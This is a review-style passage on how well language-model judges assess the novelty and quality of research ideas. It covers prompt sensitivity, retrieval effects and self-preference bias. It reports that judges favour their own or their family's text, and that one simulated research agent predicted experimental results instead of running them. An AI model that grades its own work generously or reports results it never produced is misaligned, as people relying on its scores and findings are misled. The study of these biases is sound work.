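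The highest score a judge could have reached on this test is unknown. Each author rated ideas from their own paper, so the study can't measure how often experts agree. Bao and colleagues instead used peer-review scores from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They took pairs of papers that one set of reviewers had scored differently and checked whether other reviewers put them in the same order, which happened 61.0% of the time. But these reviewers scored complete papers, and different people usually scored the two papers in a pair. A lenient reviewer on one paper and a strict reviewer on the other could reverse the order. That can't happen when one author rates both ideas, so 61% is probably too low a standard for this test.

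### Did the trained judge learn quality or taste?

Bao and colleagues also trained a judge of their own on the authors' ratings. It is a *reward model*, a model that gives each item a score and learns from people's choices between items. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − λm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here, r₁ is the model's score for the idea the author rated higher, r₂ is its score for the other, and m is the gap between the author's two ratings. The constant λ sets how much that gap counts. The last term requires the model to score two ideas further apart when the author rated them further apart. Without that term, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model that leaderboards use.

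On new pairs, the biology version agreed with authors 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The social science version reached 64%, 62% and 67% on the same measures. Three leading reward models trained on general human preferences scored between 47% and 55%. The improvement over o4-mini's direct choices is smaller, about 3 to 8 percentage points, although the test pairs weren't identical.

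These results show that a model can learn patterns in authors' ratings, but not that those patterns reflect quality. The model's prompt includes the author's own hypotheses, and authors rate ideas similar to their own as more probable and less novel. A model could match many of their choices just by measuring that similarity. None of the study's baselines ranks ideas this way, so the size of the effect is unknown. The untrained judges gained little from seeing the same hypotheses, but they had no examples showing how similarity affects authors' ratings.

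Training on a single field also helped. In biology, the specialized version matched authors on novelty 69% of the time, compared with 63% for a version trained on all fields. Bao and colleagues say the model captures "nuances of taste", and "taste" seems the right word for now. The model could help predict which ideas a particular scientist will like, but a pipeline built to maximize the model's probability score might learn to return the scientist's own beliefs.

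Asking several scientists to rate the same ideas would show whether the model has learned a standard they share. That standard could still be wrong, so researchers would also need to test it against experimental results.

### Two studies that support model judges

In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) developed an agent that looks for solutions in other fields, and they scored its proposals with a model judge. To check this choice, they had two experts and five model judges score 50 proposals from nine systems. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56, and the three best judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues concluded that model judges are a reasonable proxy for experts.

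The comparison favors the judges, because an average of two experts contains less random error than one expert's scores. If a third expert correlated with each of the first two at r, and all three spread their scores equally, the third expert's correlation with the average would be

r / √((1 + r)/2)

With a correlation of r = 0.56 between two experts' scores, a third expert's scores would probably correlate at about 0.63 with their average. The best model judges reached 0.59, which is slightly lower. With only 50 proposals, though, the uncertainty range for that figure is about 0.37 to 0.75, which is too wide to show whether the judges were as good as a third expert. If the experts' disagreements are purely random, a judge that perfectly measured the quality they agree on would reach 0.85.

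Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tested a judge on finished work. Their method looks for combinations of concepts that make sense together but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. An automated pipeline turned some of the ideas into research reports with small experiments. The researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person saw one of ten pairs of reports, so five people judged each pair.

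Artiles and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. The researchers infer that the judge matches the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

This is plausible, but ten pairs are too few to establish it. The uncertainty range for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Random guessing would match at least eight of the ten majorities about 5.5% of the time. With five votes on each pair and 58% agreement among the experts, even a judge that always sided with the majority would match only 72% to 78% of individual votes.

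The test also did not directly assess the judge on ideas, although Artiles and colleagues later used it for 360 comparisons of ideas. Ten people rated 40 ideas, but each idea had only one rater, so agreement between experts is again unknown. Those raters gave the ideas from the new method and from Claude Opus 4.7 the same average, 4.03 out of 5. The judge, answering a narrower question about originality, favored the new method, which won 55.6% of its comparisons, while Claude won 48.9%.

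### Why the studies disagree

The conclusions differ more than the numbers do.

| Study | Items | Experts with each other | Judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | More than 6,000 comparisons of proposals | 56.8% | 59.5% to 72.6% |
| Bao and colleagues | 5,000 pairs of short hypotheses | Not measured | 30% to 55% scoring separately, 53% to 61% choosing directly |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 proposals | r = 0.56 | r = 0.51 to 0.59 for the best three |
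| Artiles and colleagues | 10 pairs of reports | 58% | 68% |

Chen and colleagues report figures similar to those of Artiles and colleagues but interpret them in the opposite way. The arena's best judge scored higher than GPT-5.5, and the arena's experts agreed with each other about equally often. Chen and colleagues find their judges unreliable because they compare them with a perfect score, while Artiles and colleagues find theirs good because they compare them with a second expert. Only Bao and colleagues report clearly lower results, partly because ties are scored as errors.

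Much of the rest may come from how much the items vary in quality. The arena includes proposals from GPT-4o agents that are clearly less detailed than those from GPT-5.1, and a judge can raise its score considerably by marking down missing detail. Hwang and colleagues saw the same effect with research reports, where the benchmark matched experts far less often when only the two strongest systems were compared. The hypotheses in the authors' survey are typically one to three sentences long, so they give a judge few such clues.

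The authors also knew far more than their judges, because they had worked on the question and often knew the experiments' results. A judge saw a short summary and sometimes the authors' hypotheses. In the arena, experts and judges both had to rely mostly on the proposals. This difference could matter more than the field. In small pilots of the arena in biology and physics, with four experts each, agreement was 53.9% and 55.6%, close to the figures for computer science. The pilots didn't include model judges, so it's not known whether judges do worse in biology when the task is otherwise the same.

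Another difference is that the judges in the survey were 2025 models, which are older than GPT-5.5. In the arena, the oldest model was the weakest judge of overall quality.

### What it means to match experts who disagree

If two experts agree on 57% of choices, a model judge that agrees with an expert 57% of the time can replace one of them without lowering the agreement rate. But a single vote from either an expert or the judge is weak evidence about an idea, so a pipeline that discards ideas after one verdict will discard many that a second expert would have kept.

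Adding votes helps only if their errors differ. In the earlier case, each expert picks the more popular proposal 68.4% of the time. If five experts vote independently, their majority will pick it about 82% of the time. Five runs of a judge with the same 68.4% success rate may all make the same mistakes, in which case their majority would stay near 68%. An agreement score from single votes is the same in both cases, so a judge can match one expert and still be a poor replacement for a panel.

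The judge may also match experts for the wrong reasons. In the arena, when two systems had similar ratings, always picking the longer proposal would have matched experts on overall quality about 55.8% of the time. Experts matched each other only one percentage point more often on the pairs that several of them judged.

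## Controlled tests of models as judges of novelty

Most studies of model judges test each judge with one prompt and one setup. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges the same ideas repeatedly, changing one part of the setup at a time. Changing a few words sometimes reversed a large share of the verdicts.

### Novelty labels from peer reviews

Sternlicht and colleagues started from submissions to ICLR 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.6 extract the passages in which reviewers called a contribution new or not new, and a doctoral student agreed with its reading of 47 out of 50 passages. They then built three pools of ideas:

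- The 154 *high-novelty* ideas come from accepted papers with ratings in the top tenth of their research area. Most reviewers praised each paper's originality and none disputed it.
- The 145 *lower-novelty* ideas come from rejected papers in the bottom tenth. Most reviewers disputed their originality and none praised it.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 154 *generated* ideas. It received only the name of a research area and an instruction to propose a novel idea, and had one attempt at each without access to literature.

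Each idea is an abstract. Opus 4.6 removed experimental results from the human-written abstracts, since an untested idea has none. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the high-novelty paper they paired it with.

Three of the judges were OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) and three were Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6). All are older than today's strongest models, because their training data had to end before the conference's deadline. In the pointwise test, a judge decided whether an idea was novel enough for a top conference, and its final verdict was the majority of three runs. In the pairwise test, a judge chose the more novel of two ideas. Each comparison was repeated six times, three in each order, and an even split counted as a tie. The standard prompt included a definition of novelty and an instruction not to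 credit haphazard combinations of known methods.

### A few words that changed most verdicts

Sternlicht and colleagues also tried three much shorter pairwise prompts. In the first, they told the judge that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. In the second, they said that reviewers had judged one idea *more* novel than the other. In the third, they asked which idea is novel without mentioning reviewers' verdicts.

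The table shows how often each judge picked the high-novelty paper, with ties counted as failures. The last four columns use the same 154 pairs, each containing one paper and one generated idea.

| Judge | Human pairs, standard prompt | Generated pairs, standard prompt | "Judged novel" | "Judged more novel" | "Is novel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 39.6% | 60.4% | 33.1% | 36.4% |
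| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 63.0% | 92.2% | 60.4% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5% | 86.4% | 100% | 78.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8% | 63.0% | 79.2% | 50.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 59.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1% | 77.9% | 93.5% | 59.7% | 40.9% |

GPT-5.4 picked the paper in 144 pairs with the "judged novel" prompt but in only 63 with the "is novel" prompt, a drop of 52.6 percentage points. Its verdict changed in 86 pairs (55.8%). Ties rose only from 4 to 15, while the number of pairs in which it chose the generated idea rose from 6 to 76, so at least 66 verdicts switched from the paper to the generated idea.

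These reversals show instability whatever the true labels are, because at least one of the two verdicts on each pair must be wrong. The second is wrong if the paper is more novel, the first is wrong if the generated idea is more novel, and both are wrong if the two are equally novel. The labels only determine which prompt looks better.

Sternlicht and colleagues accept that the prompts aren't equivalent, since a judge might expect reviewers to prefer one idea but find the other more novel itself. They argue that a developer could reasonably choose any of the prompts. But accuracy fell even between two prompts that should have the same answer. If reviewers found only one idea novel, they must have found that idea more novel. Yet GPT-5.4's accuracy was 93.5% when it was asked which idea reviewers found novel, and 59.7% when it was asked which one they judged more novel.

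Differences in writing style don't explain the reversals either. The gap between the prompts widened when Opus 4.6 rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. GPT-5.4 then scored 90.3% with the "judged novel" prompt and 22.1% with the "is novel" prompt.

On pairs of human abstracts, the same prompt change shifted GPT-5.4's results by only about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by 21. A test on human abstracts alone would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge, although it was much less steady than Opus 4.6 on generated ideas.

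Opus 4.6's perfect score doesn't show that "judged novel" is the right prompt. If that wording helped judges assess novelty, it should also have helped on human pairs, but there it changed no judge's accuracy by more than 1.3 points when ties counted as half. More likely, mentioning conference reviewers leads a judge to look for the idea that resembles a real paper. Rewriting the ideas as plans removes the original phrasing, but a real paper's method may still be more specific.

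### Instructions, format, reasoning and repeated calls

Removing the warning against trivial combinations made every judge less accurate on generated pairs, by 5 to 13 points with ties counted as half. It had little effect on most judges when humans wrote both ideas. The reason may be that generated ideas are more often trivial combinations.

In the pointwise test, the same edit helped some judges and hurt others. Sternlicht and colleagues scored this test with *macro-F1*. For each possible verdict,

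F1 = 2 × correct uses of the verdict / (times the judge gives it + times it is the right answer)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. On human ideas, removing the warning raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 from 66.6 to 76.6 and lowered Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9. With the warning, GPT-5.4 called too few ideas novel, so the more lenient prompt probably corrected its threshold.

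Presenting ideas as plans changed pairwise accuracy on generated pairs by −11.7 to +1.9 points. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered scores by at most 7 points in any test, and it raised GPT-5.4's pointwise score by 6. Repeated calls mainly resolved ties. When Opus 4.5 judged each generated pair twice instead of six times, its share of ties rose from 18.2% to 33.1%. Its accuracy fell from 63.0% to 54.5% if ties counted as failures, but by only one point if they counted as half correct.

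Systems built to check novelty did worse than a plain prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues tested the Idea Novelty Checker, which retrieves and ranks papers before judging an idea against them, and The AI Scientist's novelty check, which can search up to ten times. On the set with generated ideas, these systems scored 64.2 and 77.2 using Opus 4.6, while the plain prompt scored 85.4 at low reasoning effort. Judging the whole set cost $2.59 with the plain prompt and $82.05 with The AI Scientist's check.

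Part of this gap may come from different standards of novelty. With GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist's check labeled too few ideas novel and the Idea Novelty Checker labeled too many, and both scored close to 50. Sternlicht and colleagues wrote their own prompt around the standard of a top conference, the same standard their labels use. The extra searching didn't help on this test, but the checkers might do better with a different threshold.

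### When two ideation systems compete

Developers often use a novelty judge to show that a new system has better ideas than an old one. To simulate this, Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from Opus 4.5 with ideas from Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with ideas from GPT-5.1. Nobody knows which of these ideas are more novel, so they measured only how often verdicts changed between prompts. On average, about a quarter to a third of verdicts changed, and the share for individual judges ranged from 13.0% to 56.5%.

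With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5 won 38.3% of its comparisons with Sonnet under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the "judged novel" prompt, and a developer could report either figure. Win rates under the GPT judges were much steadier, moving by at most 7.1 points. Between 13% and 25% of the GPT judges' individual verdicts changed, but many of the changes cancelled out. Such a judge may be usable for comparing systems over many ideas, but not for filtering ideas one at a time.

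### How retrieved papers can mislead a judge

When Sternlicht and colleagues supplied five related abstracts with each idea, it made little difference to how well most judges assessed novelty. The largest gain was about 16 points, for Opus 4.5 on generated pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web search, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and cost ten times as much.

To find out why, they looked at cases where retrieval made verdicts worse. In the pointwise test with generated ideas, retrieval turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts into wrong ones. They examined ten of these in which all three runs agreed with each other both before and after retrieval, so random variation is unlikely to be the cause.

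In one case, a high-novelty paper described how a visual error by one AI agent can spread and grow as other agents build on it. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 judged the problem and its remedy substantively original. When given a 2024 paper on errors that snowball within a single model, it judged the new work largely anticipated, although a reviewer had praised the multi-agent setting as new.

Another paper combined two known methods of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 identified both methods as old but accepted the combination as new, as a reviewer had. After seeing separate papers on each method, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients" and rejected it.

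Retrieval can also make an unoriginal idea look new. Sonnet 4.5 proposed a system that links taste and smell to images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first rated this as not novel, describing it as "a broad composition of known components". The retrieved papers included work on smell prediction and recipes, but none contained the whole idea, so GPT-5.4 changed its verdict to novel.

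In each case, the judge gave five abstracts too much weight. The prompt encouraged this by defining novelty "in relation to the provided related work", so an idea missing from the five abstracts could count as missing from the whole literature. The wording may not be the only problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt had no such phrase. These cases can't show how often retrieval does harm, since Sternlicht and colleagues chose them because it did. GPT-5.4's overall score on this test rose by 1.9 points with retrieval, so retrieval must have corrected about as many verdicts as it spoiled.

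### Are the generated ideas really less novel?

The accuracy figures for generated pairs depend on the assumption that the human paper is always more novel. Blind comparisons test nearly the same claim, and Si and colleagues' reviewers found the opposite. The assumption and that finding can both hold, because Si and colleagues' human ideas took a few hours to produce, while the human ideas here come from top-rated papers that reviewers specifically praised for originality. Sonnet 4.5 also had only one attempt per idea, with no selection. The assumption is reasonable, but *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, a summary from Ai2, which released the benchmark, describes these labels as weak and unverified.

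Sternlicht and colleagues had one computer science professor judge 30 pairs, each containing a human idea and a generated one, without knowing the source of either. The pairs were all 21 on which Opus 4.6 had failed to pick the human idea under the standard prompt, four of its errors on ideas by GPT-5.4, and five it had got right. The professor chose the human idea all 30 times and judged none of the generated ideas novel.

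This is good evidence that Opus 4.6's errors on Sonnet's ideas were real. It is weaker evidence about the other 133 pairs, of which the professor saw only five. The professor was also the only rater, and a second expert might have disagreed, as experts in other studies often did. The professor followed the same instructions as the judges, including the warning against combinations of known methods, and dismissed one generated idea as a "generic shallow combination". A rater with a broader definition of novelty might have accepted some of the generated ideas.

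The assumption is weakest for newer generators. Opus 4.6's verdicts differed from the labels far more often when GPT-5.4 generated the ideas, which could mean that the judge did worse or that more of the ideas were novel. Four checked pairs are too few to tell which. This makes the accuracy figures less certain but doesn't affect the count of reversed verdicts.

### When novelty labels also measure quality

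In the human pairs, the high-novelty papers are also among the best-rated submissions and the lower-novelty papers among the worst, so a judge could do well by recognizing the better paper without assessing its novelty.

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found this problem in older ICLR data. In 2022 and 2023, reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty directly. For each kind of novelty, they took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed. A paper's group correctly predicted whether it was accepted 93.5% of the time for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty.

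Only one automatic system that Liu and Zhai tested matched these scores well. RAG-Novelty, a language model that rates a paper alongside similar earlier ones, had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers on technical novelty. When they replaced the information about those earlier papers with information about papers similar to a different one, the correlation was still 0.68. The ratings were apparently based on the paper's quality, as judged from its title and abstract, and not on the earlier work.

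They also report that the correlation disappears among accepted papers. This is weaker evidence, because their figures imply that only one of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the low-rated group, so even a perfect measure of novelty would have had little variation to detect.

### Expert-like reasons with inaccurate scores

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) used the same ICLR scores to build RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas. A model rewrote each paper as a problem, an objective and an approach. They kept only papers whose novelty scores differed by at most one point, and converted each paper's average into a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Judges received the idea, the scale and an average of 25 abstracts of cited work.

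GPT-5, the best of seven models, reached a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100. Random guessing that gives each score as often as it occurs would reach about 20, because the expected F1 for each score is about equal to its share of the ideas, and the five shares average 20%. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while a judge that always answered 3 would be off by 0.86. The models' scores clustered around 3 and 4, and no model correctly identified any of the ideas that deserved a 1.

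The models' written reasons looked much better than their scores. GPT-5's reasons covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Schopf and Färber conclude that models reason like experts but can't turn their reasoning into accurate scores.

However, the coverage measure is generous. It divides the number of model arguments that the reviewers' text supports by the number of reviewers' arguments, capped at 100%. If reviewers made two points, a judge could score 100% by stating one of them in two ways. GPT-5 also added many points that the reviewers hadn't made, and listing most of the relevant arguments is easier than knowing which ones matter. The reviewers had also read complete papers and were scoring "novelty and significance" together, so the idea alone may not contain enough information to predict their scores.

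Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tested six more proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, and none had a macro-F1 above 17.1. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the novelty score from an open model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. This raised macro-F1 to between 20.0 and 25.2 for nine models, which they take as a sign that models encode better judgments internally than they output. But these results are only 0 to 5 points above random guessing, and much of the gain could come from using all five novelty scores more evenly.

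### Changing the earlier literature

Liu and Zhai's benchmark avoids human labels altogether. It keeps the paper the same and changes the collection of earlier work that a system can consult. If s(P, C) is the novelty score of paper P against collection C, then adding a copy of P to the collection should lower it:

s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C)

The score should also rise when the collection becomes less relevant and fall when the collection moves later in time. These tests check whether scores change when they should, whereas the prompt experiments checked for verdicts that changed when they shouldn't. The table shows how often scores moved in the right direction, counting no change as a failure. "Nearest paper" is a simple metric that turns texts into vectors and measures the distance to the closest paper.

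| Change to the collection | Right direction | Nearest paper | The AI Scientist's check | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | Down | 100% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase | Down | 99% | 73% | 26% |
| Spread a quarter of the paper's claims over other papers | Down | 66% | 50% | 24% |
| Use papers from a distant field | Up | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| Use later papers instead of the newest earlier ones | Down | 42% | 40% | 17% |

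RAG-Novelty, which had matched reviewers best, usually failed to react even to an exact copy. The tournament that Si and colleagues' agent uses to rank its ideas has a similar weakness. Adding a paraphrase of a paper lowered that paper's rank, but adding an unrelated paper lowered it about as much.

A system can pass these tests and still judge novelty poorly. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had named an earlier paper to dispute a submission's novelty. Adding that paper to the comparison set lowered the nearest-paper novelty score in only 25% of these cases, because the metric ignores every paper except the closest match.

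Careful comparison with specific papers seems more promising. OpenNovelty, a system that writes assessments with cited evidence, correctly identified the planted paper in every case of exact copying and in 76% to 78% of the cases with scattered claims. It produced no false positives on 99 unaltered collections. These tests used complete papers on AI topics, so it may do less well on short ideas, which contain fewer claims to check.

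### Novel questions or narrow ones?

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested judges on research questions, which come before any method. A pipeline of models reconstructed the questions behind 746 computer-science papers. Other models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five new questions. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared the best of the five with the authors' question.

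Showing the questions side by side strengthened the judges' preference for the generated ones. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question alone, and in 49.1% when they saw the two together. Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing the source of each question.

| Rater | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Authors' question less obvious | Tie |
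|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Taking the best of five gives the model a large advantage. If a judge scored all six questions at random without ties, one of the model's five would beat the authors' question 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore little evidence that it tends to rate GPT-5.5's questions as more novel. The experts' preference for the authors' questions is more informative, although the two experts agreed on only 60% of pairs.

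The experts found many generated questions too narrow and too closely tied to one source paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the model judges directly about closeness to sources, Gemini rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% of pairs, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. Gemini's choices matched Expert 1's verdicts on obviousness 72% of the time and DeepSeek's matched 76% of the time, which the researchers describe as strong agreement.

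Most of that agreement would occur by chance, because Expert 1 and both judges chose the authors' question in most pairs. If Expert 1 and Gemini had each chosen the authors' question just as often but independently of each other, they would have agreed on about 66% of pairs. Expert 2 and Gemini agreed on 46%, compared with about 48% expected by chance. Narrowness may explain why experts preferred the authors' questions overall, but the judges' ratings of narrowness barely helped predict which question an expert would choose in a given pair.

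## Models that grade their own or similar work

In Sternlicht and colleagues' main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the generated ideas and was also one of the judges. It picked the human paper over the generated idea less often than any other judge. It may have favored its own ideas or simply been a weak judge, since it also came last on pairs of human papers. The same question arises whenever a pipeline's own model, or a closely related one, scores the pipeline's ideas.

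### Four ways the score can be too high

Suppose model A runs our example pipeline and then scores the winning idea against ideas from people and from other models. Its score could be too high for any of these reasons:

- Model A favors text that it wrote itself.
- Model A favors text from its model family, so a sibling model's ideas benefit too.
- Model A favors machine-written text in general, as other companies' models may also do.
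- Model A already chose the winner from a large set of ideas, so its score repeats the errors that helped the idea win.

These problems need different remedies. Switching to another company's model would remove model A's preference for its own text, but the new judge might also favor machine-written text. Even a judge whose scores don't depend on who wrote an idea will overrate the winner if the same judge selected it.

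### Deserved and undeserved preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare news summaries and found that those better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. This suggested that self-recognition might cause the preference. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that early tests didn't check which text was better, so a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right.

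To separate deserved from undeserved preference, researchers need an independent verdict on each pair, such as an answer key. Suppose a judge's own answer is better than a rival's on 60 of 100 questions. It picks its own answer on 54 of those 60 and on 16 of the other 40. It has chosen itself 70 times when it should have done so 60 times, so its bias is 10 percentage points. In general,

bias = (1 − w) × u − w × (1 − d)

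Here, w is the share of comparisons the judge's answer deserves to win, u is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and d is how often the judge picks the other answer when its own is better. In the example, bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10. The six wins the judge wrongly denied itself partly offset the 16 it wrongly awarded itself, which is why Roytburg and colleagues study u on its own.

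Even u is hard to interpret. The judge gave the worse answer to these 40 questions, so they may be too hard for it to judge reliably, and if it guessed, it would pick its own answer half the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival's answer. If the judge picks that replacement 36% of the time and its own answer 40% of the time, only 4 percentage points are self-preference.

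They applied this control to 16 models on nine datasets, reproducing four earlier studies.

| Judge | Task | Picked its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-ended instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
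| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no remaining self-preference or graded its own answers more harshly. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

On the same kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than they picked other models' worse summaries. This weakens the original finding, but GPT-5, which is from the same family as both judges, decided which summaries were worse.

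The remaining 10.4% is unevenly spread. On multiple-choice questions, the excess rose steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Research pipelines tend to run on large models, so the average may understate the excess in their scores. The same control is hard to apply to research ideas because it requires a reliable verdict on which of two ideas is worse, and experts often disagree about that.

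### Preference for a model family

When there is no answer key, a judge can be compared with other judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers to general prompts. No judge scored its own answers, so any extra support it gave its family can't be a preference for its own text.

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points more than the other three judges did. Qwen answers received 62.0% of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Comparing a judge's score for its own family with its score for other families is misleading here, because it makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased (62.0% against an average of 46.0%) and the Yi judge look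 neutral (49.7% against 50.1%).

Judges from all four model families favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The preference remained when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human verdicts on a subset of the answers. Familiarity may explain part of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per word fragment, and controlling for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. A judge could therefore favor its own family's text without being able to recognize it, though the researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

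When a panel included a judge from one candidate's family, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families. Family preference accounts for only part of this difference, because removing one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. The judges also reversed their verdicts in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed. The researchers counted these reversals as ties, which probably makes the measured preference too small.

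### Yes-or-no criteria

A rubric divides a judgment into separate criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. This leaves less room for taste than a score out of ten, so it might be expected to prevent self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as both writers and judges. They looked only at criteria that an output had failed and calculated

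ratio = share of its own failures the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures it passes

If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Some criteria were completely objective. On instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. The effect was much larger when the criteria were tests that code had to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, GPT-oss-120B 6.0 and GPT-5 20.2.

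GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because its denominator is small. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so it seldom passed other models' faulty code. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the code by how often judges misjudged it. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the high ratio.

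On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more out of 100 than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer. The two Llama judges graded their own answers more strictly than those of unrelated models. The verdicts treated as correct came from a vote of five models that included every judge's family, so these figures may understate self-preference.

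Self-preference was worst in pairwise comparisons, perhaps because a judge can more easily recognize its own text beside another model's. In the code test, self-preference was concentrated in outputs the judge said it had written, with a ratio of 1.88 for these and 0.72 for the rest. This fits the self-recognition theory, although a judge might also be more likely to claim outputs it rates highly.

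### A shared taste for machine writing

If several models judge one another's text, the results can show whether each prefers its own or all of them prefer machine writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in the journal *PNAS*. Five models each described the same products, paper abstracts and films, and then chose between a machine description and a human one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the results with the formula

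y = μ + a + b + γ

Here, y is how often a given judge picks a given writer's text over the human text, μ is the overall average, a is the tendency of all judges to pick that writer's text, and b is the judge's general tendency to pick machine text. The last term, γ, applies only when the writer and the judge are the same model, and measures the model's preference for its own text after accounting for the other terms.

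For paper abstracts, judges picked their own model's version 60.5% of the time and other models' versions 61.5% of the time. Over all three kinds of text, the extra preference for a judge's own model (γ) was 1.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −0.8 to 4.6. The models' shared preference for AI-written text was far larger. All five picked GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people picked them 36% of the time.

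The study could have missed an own-model preference smaller than about 3 points, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

A bias toward machine writing would also affect the scores of complete papers. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated several rounds of research and peer review. An agent running on DeepSeek models wrote a paper from the keywords of each of 100 human-written ICLR submissions. To save time, the agent predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. DeepSeek-R1 then played the reviewers, the authors responding to them, and the area chair. A paper passed if its average score reached 6.

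| First round | Human papers | Machine papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Scored higher than the paper with the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

A model revised the rejected papers in response to their reviews and resubmitted them for up to five more rounds. The first revision raised average scores by 0.30 for machine papers and 0.36 for human papers, though the revised human papers were by then partly machine-written. All the machine papers had passed by the third round, but 5% of the human papers still hadn't passed by the sixth. Real ICLR reviewers had given those papers middling scores and accepted one of them.

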